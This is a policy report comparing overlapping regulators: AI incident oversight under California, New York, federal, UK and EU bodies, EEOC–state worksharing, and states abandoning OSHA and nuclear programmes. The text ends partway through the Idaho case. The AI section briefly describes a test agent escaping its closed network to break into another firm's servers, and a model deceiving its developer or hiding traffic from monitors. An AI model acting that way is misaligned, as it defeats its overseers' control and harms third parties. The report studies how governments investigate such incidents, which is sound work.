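# Dividing Investigations Among Overlapping AI Oversight Bodies

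## Concurrent jurisdiction and the bodies that oversee AI

Concurrent jurisdiction is the legal power of two or more authorities over the same conduct or event. It is common in countries with several levels of government or several specialised regulators. A factory fire, for example, can concern the labour inspectorate, the environmental agency and the public prosecutor, and each can investigate without the others' permission. Companies that develop advanced AI now face a similar arrangement. In the United States, state offices, a federal testing centre and the general consumer regulator all have some role in overseeing them. In Europe, the European Commission and the authorities of the member states share this role, and the United Kingdom has its own evaluator. Governments set up these bodies at different times and for different purposes, and mostly did not specify which should go first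 when an event concerns several of them.

Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. It has switched off the usual safeguards and put the model in a closed network, where it runs as an agent, taking many steps without a person's approval. The agent finds a way onto the internet, breaks into the servers of a software firm in New York and copies customer records, some of them about people in Germany. Nobody is hurt. This case is invented, but *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a similar real one from July 2026.

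California has an obvious claim to jurisdiction. Its frontier AI law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires frontier developers (companies that train models above a set threshold of computing power) to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It is doubtful that this break-in counts, and the company makes the first judgement itself. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. That might include an agent that hid its traffic from the company's monitors, but probably not one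 that only found an open connection.

The federal centre's claim rests on voluntary guidance. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. In October 2026 it issued guidance with the National Security Agency and others on "SI control incidents", SI being the Trump administration's term for AI. NSA (2026) defines these as significant actions by agents, with real-world impacts, outside the user's intent, and its examples include agents that exploit vulnerabilities to gain unauthorised access. This definition clearly covers the San Francisco break-in, but the guidance only encourages organisations to follow its ten practices. The legally binding definition may not cover the break-in.

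The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer regulator, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI statute. A company that had told its customers its tests were safely contained might have deceived them. The European Commission's AI Office could take an interest if the model, or an earlier version of it, is on the European market, and a German data protection authority could ask about the copied records.

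### Terms for dividing a case

Some arrangements concern the report itself. Under *dual filing*, a report filed with one authority also counts as filed with another. If California and New York agreed to this, a report filed in California would also meet New York's deadline. In a *referral*, one authority passes a report or case to another that may act on it. The California Legislature allowed the Office of Emergency Services or the state's Attorney General to send incident reports to the federal government, among others, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

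Other arrangements determine which authority works on a case. *Deferral* means that one authority holds back, for a time or on conditions, so that another authority or its rules can govern the matter. For example, the FTC might wait sixty days while California's Attorney General interviews the engineers. A *worksharing agreement* sets out in writing which of two authorities handles which cases and how they exchange files. California and New York could agree that each investigates the developers based in its own state and sends the other its findings. They would need a secure channel, and Narayan proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulation. A *lead authority* runs a case on behalf of, or ahead of, the other authorities with an interest in it. Under European data protection law, a company with its European headquarters in Dublin deals mainly with the Irish authority,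 even over a complaint from Berlin.

*Substituted compliance* and *preemption* can both lead a company to follow a federal rule in place of a state one, but they differ in whether state law still applies. Substituted compliance lets a company satisfy one authority's requirement by meeting another's. California's emergency office may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer that declares it will follow that rule then complies with state law by doing so. California keeps jurisdiction, because a breach of the designated federal rule also violates the state statute. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. If Congress reserved AI incident reports to a federal agency, the San Francisco company would owe California no report, even if the federal agency did little with the one it received.

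*Forum shopping* is arranging one's affairs or reports so that a preferred authority gets the case. S.B. 53, though carefully drafted, leaves room for it. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the statute requires the developer to tell "an authority" suited to the incident within 24 hours, but does not specify which one. A developer could therefore report to an agency where it has a friendly contact instead of one with a hostile prosecutor.

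### Four tasks inside one investigation

Investigating an incident involves at least four separate jobs, and a government can give each to a different body.

Receiving reports requires a secure mailbox, staff who can tell a serious report from a trivial one, and rules on confidentiality. Finding the cause of an incident requires logs, interviews and a preserved copy of the model as it was at the time. Testing the model requires computing power, specialists and access to the model, perhaps with its safeguards off. Punishing violations requires a legal standard, evidence that would hold up in court, and a right for the company to defend itself.

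One good reason to separate investigation from enforcement is that engineers may speak more freely to someone who cannot fine their employer. This is one argument for the American practice in aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board finds the causes of crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. There is also a reason to combine testing with rule-writing, since a body that does both can turn what it learns into a requirement without first persuading anyone else. The US car safety agency crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) contrasts with AI.

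New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, assigns incident reporting and enforcement to different bodies. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), an office in the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports, generally within 72 hours. The Attorney General enforces the act, and private parties cannot sue, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November 2026, while the receiving office, known as DIGIT, opened its register of large developers.

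American AI law does not clearly make anyone responsible for finding the cause of an incident, so by default the developer investigates itself. California's emergency office must "review" the reports it gets and publish anonymised totals each year, but S.B. 53 does not require it to establish what happened. An attorney general or the FTC can investigate further, but they look for violations, and an agent can escape a test without anyone having broken a law. New York's office may consider asking for information after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, and using that power could narrow the gap. The federal centre's role is preparatory. Raunak and Cihon (2026), presenting NIST's part in the national AI Action Plan, described work on standards, response frameworks and technical kits for other organisations' incident teams. NIST's *Information Sharing,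 Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the same workshop, has separate headings for sharing, reporting and response, but none for causes or penalties.

### Evaluators and regulators

CAISSI is the third name of a small organisation that began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It was still called CAISI at the May 2026 workshop, but by 20 October the NSA's announcement used the current name. Its legal basis is weak. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had advanced a bill to put the centre into law.

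NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The listed duties include no power to demand documents, enter buildings or impose fines. They do include representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which could make the center an awkward partner for a European regulator that wanted help with the San Francisco case.

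The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is also an evaluator without regulatory powers, but it has a much larger budget. ABC News puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. The extra money pays for testers and computing power, which may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it doesn't give UK AISI any more power over a company that refuses.

A regulator with compulsory powers can send a legal demand for the logs and ask a court to enforce it. An evaluator without those powers depends on the company's cooperation, and the company decides which version of the model to hand over, for how long, and often what the evaluator may publish. Voluntary access may work well in ordinary times, because the evaluator offers expertise and early warning of dangerous flaws, the company has little to fear from it, and neither has to wait for lawyers. By 2026 the American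 centre had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Voluntary access is weakest just after an accident, when the company has most to hide and its lawyers may advise it to say little. Passing the evaluator's findings to a regulator would help the regulator in that case, but might make companies more guarded with the evaluator afterwards.

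The table lists the main bodies as of December 2026. Illinois has also approved a frontier AI law and appears later with the other states.

| Body | May receive | May demand | May test | May penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Critical safety incident reports; reports from AI company employees | Regular summaries of risk from internal use; evidence through a lawsuit | No testing role | Attorney General sues large developers for up to $1 million per violation |
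| New York: DIGIT and Attorney General (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident reports | Risk summaries; more if DIGIT makes rules for it | No testing role | Attorney General enforces |
| CAISSI | What developers choose to share | Nothing | Models, by voluntary agreement | Nothing |
| UK AISI | What developers choose to share | Nothing | Models, by voluntary agreement | Nothing |
| FTC | Complaints from anyone | Documents and testimony | No dedicated model testing | Orders to change conduct; fines mainly for breach of an order or rule |
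| EU AI Office | Serious incident reports on the most capable general-purpose models | Documents and information | Models, itself or through experts | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| National market surveillance authorities in the EU | Serious incident reports on high-risk AI systems | Documents and, on conditions, source code | AI systems in their own country | Fines under national law, within EU limits |

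Only the European bodies have substantial entries in every column. In the United States, the organisation that knows how to test frontier models has no power to require the tests. Other US bodies can compel evidence but have no programme for testing these models.

### Backup or duplication

The best-known argument for overlap comes from engineering, where a system with a spare part can survive the failure of any one part. Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) brought this argument into the study of government, where the same may hold for public agencies. If two offices each miss one serious incident in five, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in twenty-five (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

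This calculation depends heavily on the two offices' misses being unconnected. Suppose that in one case in ten, neither office hears of the incident because the developer never recognises or reports it. For each office still to miss one in five incidents overall, it must miss about one in nine of those that developers do report. Together the offices then miss 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or roughly 11%, and adding more offices that rely on developer reports can't bring the figure below 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a second body adds little if it only receives the same company's reports, and much more if it tests the model or reads the logs itself.

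Overlap also guards against pressure on any one body. ABC News cites two former officials who said CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. If the worry about its independence is justified, a state office or foreign evaluator that reaches its own view is a useful check, provided it has its own access.

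Overlapping jurisdiction can, however, duplicate work. CSIS found that New York sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, while deadlines in California and Europe depend on severity. The people filing these reports may also be the ones still trying to contain the agent. Authorities can also conflict with one another. One may want the model frozen as evidence while another wants it retrained immediately, or one may publish findings that another has promised to keep secret.

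Perhaps worse than either, each body may assume that another is handling the matter. An office has less reason to hurry when it knows a second office exists, and a minister or governor can always blame another body afterwards. The Future Society (2026), in its report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, listed among its main points that "response capacity exists on paper only" and that enforcement architecture is largely absent. If so, an incident can go uninvestigated even where many authorities oversee AI.

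*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, 2012), a study of American federal agencies, accepts that legislatures will keep granting overlapping powers and argues that coordination is often better than merging or abolishing agencies. The tools it discusses include duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint rules and direction from the President. The argument seems sound but incomplete. It fits the arithmetic above, since coordination can remove the duplicate form while keeping the second test. But a President can order two federal agencies to cooperate, and no one has that authority over regulators in Sacramento, Washington and Brussels together. Bodies without a common superior have to bargain, or wait for a statute that tells them what to do.

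## Dual filing and deferral in US job discrimination cases

US job discrimination cases are divided among agencies partly by statute and partly by agreements between the agencies. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it and later laws on matters such as age and disability. Many states and cities have similar laws and their own agencies to enforce them. A woman in Denver who loses her job because of her sex may therefore have claims under both federal and Colorado law.

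Congress gave the state agency the first chance to handle a job discrimination case. The EEOC's worksharing agreements with about 90 state and local agencies often reverse that order and spare the worker from filing twice. The EEOC also pays these agencies for the cases they finish, though since 2025 it has refused to pay for some kinds of cases.

### One charge, two agencies

The process begins with a *charge*, a written complaint in which a worker names an employer and describes what it did. Under the EEOC's model agreement for fiscal year 2012, the two agencies "each designate the other as its agent" for receiving charges. An agent's acts count legally as those of the person it acts for, so a worker who files a charge with the state agency has also filed it with the EEOC. But the same clause withholds "the right of one Agency to determine the jurisdiction of the other", so a state clerk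 can accept a charge for the EEOC but can't rule that it falls outside the EEOC's jurisdiction.

Within ten days, the agency that took the charge tells the worker and the employer that the charge counts under both laws. Normally that agency also investigates, while the other waits, reviews the result and closes its file. An employer that has settled with a local agency may therefore get a separate dismissal notice from the EEOC, according to EEOC's *State and Local Agencies* (2001), a guide for small businesses. Sometimes the state continues after the EEOC has stopped, because state law covers smaller employers or extra grounds such as marital status.

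The agency that receives a charge normally investigates it, but there are exceptions. The EEOC investigates charges against the state agency. Each agency investigates charges that an employer punished someone for cooperating with that agency. The state agency investigates charges that include a ground only state law covers, since the EEOC could deal with only part of the charge. Either agency may also ask the other for a particular case.

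The California Civil Rights Department's *Worksharing Agreement* for fiscal year 2022 added a procedure for joint investigations, in which the two agencies' directors put the division of labour in writing and normally tell the employer about it. An EEOC commissioner can file a charge without a worker's complaint, and the agreement required the EEOC to tell California when one did. If California already had an investigation or lawsuit on the same issues, the two agencies had to consult. California had to do the same for the EEOC when its own director filed a charge.

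The contract that the EEOC (2026) and California signed in August 2026 keeps the clause on joint investigations but drops this duty to consult. The governing regulation, EEOC's *Filing; deferrals to State and local agencies*, still requires notice of a commissioner's charge, and the state can claim the first 60 days to handle the charge if it asks within ten days.

The 2026 contract also omits a provision that may matter more to workers. The 2012 model and California's 2022 agreement both assigned a charge to the state if "internal administrative EEOC policy" obliged the EEOC to dismiss it and state law did not, which gave workers a fallback when federal priorities changed. The 2026 contract has a similar fallback only when a court order stops the EEOC. A worker can still go to the state directly, but the agreement no longer makes the state the first investigator of charges the EEOC chooses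 to drop.

### The 180, 300 and 60 days

A worker normally has 180 days after the alleged discrimination to file with the EEOC, or 300 days if the worker starts with a state or local agency with authority over the practice. The statute also reserves time for that agency to act first, so nobody can file the charge with the EEOC until 60 days after the state proceedings began, unless the state has "terminated" them earlier. When a worker goes to the EEOC first, it can send the charge to the state and hold its own copy until the 60 days have passed.

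The EEOC can treat a charge as filed only 60 days after the state receives it, so the state must receive it by day 240 for the charge to meet the 300-day deadline. The Supreme Court reached this result in *Mohasco Corp. v. Silver* (1980). The EEOC received Ralph Silver's letter 291 days after his employer dismissed him and passed it to New York's agency. With 60 days added, the letter counted as filed on day 351, which was too late.

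*Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Commercial Office Products Company* (1988) concerned almost the same delay but had the opposite result. Suanne Leerssen went to the EEOC 290 days after her dismissal, alleging sex discrimination. Colorado's agency had a worksharing agreement in which it waived its 60 days for charges that the EEOC would process. The employer refused to comply with an EEOC subpoena for evidence, arguing that Colorado had not "terminated" its proceedings because the state kept the right to act once the EEOC had finished. Two lower courts agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that a state agency terminates its proceedings when it declares that it will not act for a set period, even if it may return to the case later. Leerssen's charge therefore counted from day 290.

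The table shows five cases, assuming that the EEOC forwards each charge to the state on the day it arrives and that the state does not finish early.

| Day the EEOC receives the charge | State waiver? | Day it counts as filed | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | No | 290 | Yes |
| 240 | No | 300 | Yes |
| 291 (Silver) | No | 351 | No |
| 290 (Leerssen) | Yes | 290 | Yes |
| 301 | Yes | 301 | No |

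The majority accepted the EEOC's reading of an ambiguous word because it found that reading reasonable. Agencies that relied on a similar reading of a new statute could not count on the same judicial deference, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Court told judges to resolve such ambiguities themselves, although it left older rulings in force.

Leerssen had also missed Colorado's 180-day deadline. The Court still allowed her the 300-day federal deadline, partly because laypeople start these cases and another filing rule would confuse them.

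Agreements between the EEOC and state agencies now account for filing deadlines. Under California's 2026 contract, the EEOC investigates Title VII and disability charges that the state receives 240 days or more after the event, and the state's waiver lets those charges count as filed immediately. Workers do not need to know about these terms for them to apply. In *Jones v. Federal Express* (2020), a trial court had dismissed the claim as late, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the 300-day limit even though Jones had never filed with Tennessee's agency. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the appeals court held that Tennessee's agreement with the EEOC triggered the 300-day limit automatically, without a separate state filing.

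### Reviewing and paying for the state's work

Title VII requires the EEOC to give "substantial weight" to a state agency's final findings. Before giving them that weight, EEOC staff may read the state's file to check that the agency had jurisdiction and investigated every relevant issue under the right legal theory, that the worker got any relief due, and that somebody will monitor any settlement.

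EEOC staff must review every case from an uncertified partner agency but only 10% of cases from a certified one. *Fair Employment Practices Agencies Evaluation* (2024), which the research firm Clarus carried out for the EEOC Office of Inspector General, found that the EEOC had certified 80 of its 90 partners. To qualify, an agency goes through four years of full review and then a fifth year in which headquarters checks every case again, but 65 of the 80 qualified in the 1980s. The EEOC's handbook suggests reviewing each certification about every three years. Staff gave the evaluators inconsistent accounts of what that review involves, and some people questioned whether it was a rubber stamp.

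The EEOC pays by the case. Under the 2026 contract, California receives $850 for each charge it resolves and $125 for certain charges that it takes in and passes on, up to a total of $478,000, which would cover about 560 resolutions. The EEOC pays nothing for a charge that the state dismisses for lack of jurisdiction, unless the state had to investigate to find that out. Otherwise, the state receives the same $850 for a settlement that took months to negotiate as for a finding that the worker had no case.

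With a flat price, the quickest closure an agency can defend is also the most profitable, so the quality of its work depends heavily on the EEOC's review. If California's agency is certified, the EEOC could meet its minimum by reading about 56 of those 560 files. The contract sensibly allows the EEOC to reduce its payments or demand some back if the state cuts its agency's budget because federal money is coming in. But it doesn't guarantee that the federal money will come promptly. The EEOC pays nothing under the contract until it is signed, and the parties signed in August 2026, more than ten months into the year it covers.

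Some state agencies depend on this money more than others. New York State's agency told HR Dive that it expected to lead about 2,000 shared cases a year and received about $2.2 million for them, roughly 5% of its budget. According to the law firm Parker Poe's *EEOC Ends Payments to State Agencies to Investigate Gender Identity* (2025), federal payments are a substantial part of state agencies' funding in general, and South Carolina's agency handles most of the charges filed in that state.

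### Shared files and later lawsuits

The rules on passing files have tightened with each of the three agreements. The 2012 model made available "any information that may assist each Agency", provided that the recipient followed the confidentiality duties of the agency that supplied it. California's 2022 agreement let each side withhold privileged material and its internal deliberations, and barred the recipient from giving a file to third parties without written consent or a court order.

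The 2026 contract also applies that bar to other government agencies and adds an exception for disclosures the law permits. Under the contract, shared information "cannot be used outside the investigative process". Read literally, this could stop California from using an EEOC document in court, though another clause anticipates lawsuits that involve such material. California may not reveal the existence of a charge it learned of from the EEOC until someone sues over it. What the parties said in settlement talks also stays secret.

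A state agency's rejection of a discrimination complaint does not by itself block a federal Title VII suit, but a state court judgment upholding it can, so a worker could easily misjudge whether to appeal. In *Kremer v. Chemical Construction Corp.* (1982), New York's agency had rejected a discrimination complaint, and the worker appealed to a state court and lost. The Supreme Court held that he could not then bring the same claim under Title VII, because federal courts must respect a state court's judgment. In *University of Tennessee v. Elliott* (1986), a state administrative judge had found no racial motive behind a university's attempt to dismiss a Black employee, who did not appeal to a state court. The Supreme Court held that this finding did not bind the federal court on his Title VII claim, though it could still bind him on the same facts under other civil rights statutes.

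Worksharing saves the second agency an investigation, but the first agency's finding usually doesn't end the dispute for the employer. The EEOC can disagree with the state, and a worker who has lost before both agencies can usually still sue under Title VII. Letting one agency investigate for both is less risky as a result.

### Volume, delay and quality

State and local partners received 37,208 charges in fiscal 2025 and resolved 40,923, according to the EEOC's budget request for fiscal 2027. The EEOC resolved another 90,743 itself, so its partners accounted for nearly a third of the combined resolutions.

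They also had 63,974 charges pending at the end of that year, up from 56,744 two years earlier. At the 2025 pace, this is about 570 days of work, while California's contract calls for an inventory of less than 365 days. The increase is odd because partners resolved more charges than they received in both 2024 and 2025, which should have reduced the number pending by about 5,400 over the two years. Instead, it rose by about 7,200. Transfers between agencies or late data entry might account for the gap, but the budget request does not explain it.

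Clarus also had trouble with EEOC data, because the commission's case system could not reliably show whether staff had completed the required reviews or how often they sent a state's work back. All 22 EEOC respondents to a survey question said that reviews always or often followed the handbook strictly. They may be right, but they were describing their own programme, and the evaluators could not check their answers. All but one of 77 respondents were satisfied with relations between the agencies. That is an achievement for bodies with overlapping powers, but it is weak evidence that workers get good decisions.

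Many state agencies told the evaluators that they were short of staff and had backlogs. Maryland's agency has a serious backlog. The Maryland General Assembly's budget analysis, *Maryland Commission on Civil Rights* (2026), found that the state's employment cases took an average of 531 days in fiscal 2025, up from 350 the year before and against a target of 180. At the end of June 2025, 572 cases had no investigator. Workers typically waited two months for a first interview. A worker whose charge goes to Maryland's agency keeps her federal rights, but she may wait a long time for anyone to act on her charge.

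### The 2025 payment change

In May 2025 the EEOC told its partner agencies that it would stop paying them for two categories of charge. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Cuts Funding to States’ Workplace Transgender Bias Probes* (2025), whose reporter saw the memo of 20 May, says the partners would get no "credit for intakes or charge resolutions" affected by two of President Trump's executive orders. One order directs the government to recognise only two sexes, and the EEOC applied it to charges about gender identity. The other tells federal agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability, under which a neutral policy can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others. The change applied retroactively from 20 January, so some partners stood to lose payment for work they had already done.

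The EEOC declined to comment at the time, but state agencies in New York and Maryland and New York City's commission confirmed the memo to HR Dive. The 2026 contract with California leaves no doubt, since it excludes matters under the same two orders by number. Although the EEOC had stopped paying for certain cases, its total budget for state and local work stayed at $30 million in fiscal 2026, and it asked for $32 million for 2027.

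New York and New Jersey said that they would continue to investigate these charges under their own laws. Many of the charges stalled at the EEOC. FreeState Justice, a legal charity for LGBTQ+ people in Baltimore, sued the EEOC over this in July 2025. *FreeState Justice v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, recounts the charity's allegations, which the court assumed to be true for the purpose of the ruling without testing them. FreeState alleged that the EEOC stopped processing sexual orientation and gender identity charges around 30 January 2025, and that it later resumed work on gender identity charges about hiring, firing and promotion, but not on those about harassment or retaliation. The Associated Press reported in July 2025 that even the charges the EEOC would consider needed a senior attorney's review and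 then approval from its chair, Andrea Lucas.

FreeState began sending its transgender clients to Maryland's agency. It complained that they now had to file separate charges with separate agencies and lost access to documents the EEOC would have shared, such as the employer's written reply. It also said that Maryland's process was slower and tended to produce different results. The 531-day average makes the claim about speed plausible. However, the payment change probably didn't cause Maryland's delays, since those figures cover a year that ended in June 2025 and the state has since budgeted for more federal money. The EEOC's workload tables don't list the affected charges separately, so it is hard to tell how many workers were in this position.

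The court called the EEOC's decision "deeply troubling" but dismissed the case in June 2026. It held that FreeState had no standing, because federal courts can't order the executive branch to investigate more. In *Cross v. EEOC* (2025), another federal court had said the same about disparate-impact charges. FreeState's lawyers have appealed, according to the National Women's Law Center's *NWLC and Democracy Forward File Appeal to Restore Fed Workplace Protections*. If the ruling stands, an agency with clear jurisdiction can keep accepting a type of complaint while declining to investigate it, and the complainants will have little recourse against the agency.

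The exclusion may also have reopened the gap that *Commercial Office Products* closed. California's 2026 contract allows dual filing of the excluded charges, but the state's 60-day waiver does not cover them. Suppose a transgender worker brings a harassment charge to the EEOC on day 290. Without the waiver, it would count as filed on day 350, after the 300-day deadline. The regulation lets the state save the charge by waiving its 60 days for that case. But the contract relieves California of deciding which charges fall under the exclusion, so the worker and the state might both miss the problem until it is too late. A court might well refuse to read the contract so strictly, but until one does, a worker in this position would be wise to file before day 240.

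### When the company makes the report

Much of this system exists because a worker can lose her right to sue by filing with the wrong office or filing too late. Mutual receipt, the waiver and the automatic 300 days all protect her from that. A frontier developer that reports its own incident is meeting a duty, usually within days, and has no claim to preserve. It also has lawyers who know where the report should go. Dual filing would still be useful for AI incidents, but mainly because it would save the developer paperwork and ensure that both offices received the same account.

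Having the first recipient investigate would work badly for AI incidents, because a company that reports its own incident would be choosing its own investigator. In a discrimination case, the worker chooses the agency, and the worker's interests are opposed to those of the employer under investigation. If California and New York adopted dual filing, they would need to assign cases by something the company can't easily change after the incident, such as the location of its headquarters or the kind of harm. The EEOC's agreements already assign some charges by category, so the states could adapt that part of the model.

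A complainant also acts as a check on the agencies. She can rebut the employer's story, ask the EEOC to review the state's work, and go to court if both agencies do nothing. By contrast, few people outside the company may know that an AI incident happened, and New York's frontier AI law gives private parties no right to sue, so the second agency's review would be almost the only check on the first. Sampling one file in ten would be too little. With few serious incidents a year, the second agency could read every file, and it should record what it finds.

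Reports from a developer's own employees are closer to a discrimination charge. An engineer who warns a state office about a hidden incident may not know which office has jurisdiction, and she risks losing her job. Mutual receipt would help her, because a report to either office would count as a report to both. The rule that each agency investigates retaliation against its own witnesses could apply here with little change, if the agency has the legal power to act on such retaliation.

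Payment per case would be harder to copy. A flat $850 works tolerably for tens of thousands of similar charges, but one AI incident might take an afternoon to understand and another might take six months of specialist testing. A federal centre that wanted help from a state office would do better to pay for staff and computing power. The state would still need its own funds for any incidents that the federal government later declined to pay for.

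The commissioner's charge, which an agency starts without a complainant, is the closest match to an AI incident. California's 2022 agreement required the EEOC to announce such a charge and to consult the state if it was already working on the same issues. Two AI authorities could adopt the same duties without deciding in advance which should lead.

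## Workplace safety and nuclear programmes that states gave up

When the EEOC stopped paying for some discrimination cases, New York and New Jersey said they would continue under their own laws. In workplace safety and nuclear materials regulation, states were sometimes the ones that stopped. Congress had given both jobs to federal agencies but let states take them over if they met certain conditions. When a state later gave back all or part of the work, the federal agency had to find inspectors and money, sometimes within weeks.

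The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, inspects workplaces and fines employers for dangerous conditions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses radioactive materials, including those that hospitals, universities and factories use.

### How a state takes over, and how power returns

Section 18 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, reproduced in OSHA's *State Jurisdiction and State Plans*, lets a state submit a plan to run its own programme. The state's standards and enforcement must be "at least as effective" as the federal ones. The state must also promise adequate money and qualified staff, and cover its own public employees, whom the federal act leaves out. OSHA pays up to half the programme's cost.

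OSHA approves state plans in two stages. After initial approval, it may still inspect and fine employers alongside the state, though it often agrees in writing to hold back. After at least three years, it can grant final approval if the state's actual performance meets the test, and it then gives up enforcement over everything the plan covers. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2013), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 22 state programmes covering private employers, 15 of them with final approval.

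A state can give up its workplace safety programme at any time. To end a programme against the state's wishes, OSHA must give notice, offer a hearing and find that the state has substantially failed to follow its plan. The state can then appeal to a federal court.

Section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Cooperation with States*, lets the NRC hand over licensing and inspection of certain materials to an "Agreement State". Under this section, the governor certifies that the state's programme is "adequate" to protect public health, and the NRC must find it "compatible" with its own. OSHA's test sets a minimum that states may exceed, whereas compatibility also requires some uniformity, for example in radiation dose limits. The NRC can end or suspend all or part of an agreement at the governor's request, or on its own initiative after notice and an opportunity for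 a hearing. It must find that public health requires this or that the state has not met the section's requirements. The NRC can also suspend an agreement temporarily in an emergency, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*.

Both agencies must keep checking the states' work. In the 1980s OSHA did this mainly with statistics. Gainer (1988), in *OSHA's Monitoring and Evaluation of State Programs*, testified for GAO that OSHA collected over 300 measures and compared about 65 of them with its own results each quarter, but set no targets. Because the federal results varied, a state whose performance stayed the same could match them one quarter and differ from them the next. OSHA's only sanction was to withdraw its approval of a state's program. It had never done so, and doing so would have left it paying the whole cost of inspections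 in that state. Gainer reasonably concluded that this discouraged OSHA from examining the states closely.

### California, 1987 to 1989

In January 1987 Governor George Deukmejian of California announced a budget with no money for private-sector safety inspections. He argued that state taxpayers should not fund a service when a comparable one was available elsewhere. He notified the Department of Labor on 6 February, and the federal OSHA took over on 1 July. The legislature had restored the money, but the governor refused to spend it. A state appeals court ruled in October that he had no authority to end the programme this way, but he appealed and the federal inspectors stayed.

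OSHA had almost five months' notice and full legal authority over the state's 9.5 million private-sector workers, about a tenth of the American workforce, but it carried out far fewer inspections than the state had. State inspectors had averaged 4,672 inspections a quarter over the previous two years, according to Gainer. OSHA carried out 2,059 in its first quarter and 1,211 in its second. It also had fewer staff. The state had employed 271 people in enforcement at the end of 1986, while OSHA had 158 employees in California in February 1988, 30 of them on loan from other offices.

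The takeover also weakened OSHA elsewhere. By June 1988 OSHA expected a third of its 1,100 inspectors and supervisors to have spent between two weeks and four months in California. It kept up the number of inspections nationally by moving staff from other work, including monitoring other states' programmes.

Only 4 of OSHA's 128 permanent employees in California came from the state programme. The state had paid about 20% more, and candidates hesitated to take federal posts that might soon disappear. GAO's *OSHA's Resumption of Private Sector Enforcement Activities in California* (1988) found that OSHA had no contingency plan for a state's withdrawal and could not use state staff it had trained because it had no agreement with California.

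Funding cuts probably explain much of the drop in inspections. Combined state and federal spending on worker protection in California was due to fall from $33 million to $16 million in fiscal 1988. The state's share fell by $16 million and OSHA did not replace it, so even a perfectly organised handover would have left far fewer inspectors.

Workers also lost some legal protection. California had about 2,400 safety standards to OSHA's 700, although part of that difference came from how each government divided up its rules. State inspectors could stop imminently dangerous work on the spot, whereas OSHA needed a court order.

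It is unclear whether more people were hurt as a result. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Sharp Rise in Workplace Injuries, Sickness* reported that injuries and illnesses rose 11% in the first half of 1988 compared with a year earlier. Private employment had grown by 3.9%, so the rise per worker was about 7%. The state's chief labour statistician called the change insignificant, and the half-yearly rate had varied by more than that since 1984, from 1.61 to 1.80 per 100 workers. In the Los Angeles Times' *Official Admits That Cal/OSHA Was Superior to Federal Effort*, the state's safety chief, who opposed restoring the programme, said that deaths caused by violations had fallen, but a legislative consultant replied that the figures were not comparable. The safety chief also conceded that the state programme had been stronger in several respects.

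In November 1988 voters approved Proposition 97 by 53.41% to 46.59%, requiring the state to fund the programme again, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 97, Cal-OSHA Program Initiative (1988)*. GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1989) found that in early April 1989 the state had about 95 compliance officers, many of them from the old programme, against 214 authorised posts. The state resumed enforcement at the start of May, 22 months after it had stopped, and planned to reach full staffing in October. Federal officials kept some jurisdiction for those five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989).

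### Idaho, 1991

Idaho's nuclear materials programme was much smaller, with about 130 licences. NRC guidelines called for 1 to 1.5 full-time staff per 100 licences. Idaho met them in July 1987, but two of its health physicists (specialists in radiation safety) left soon afterwards. From June 1990 only one remained, and he spent part of his time on X-ray work. By early 1991 between 50 and 60 inspections were overdue, according to the NRC staff paper *Reassertion of Regulatory Authority in the State of Idaho* (Denton, 1991).

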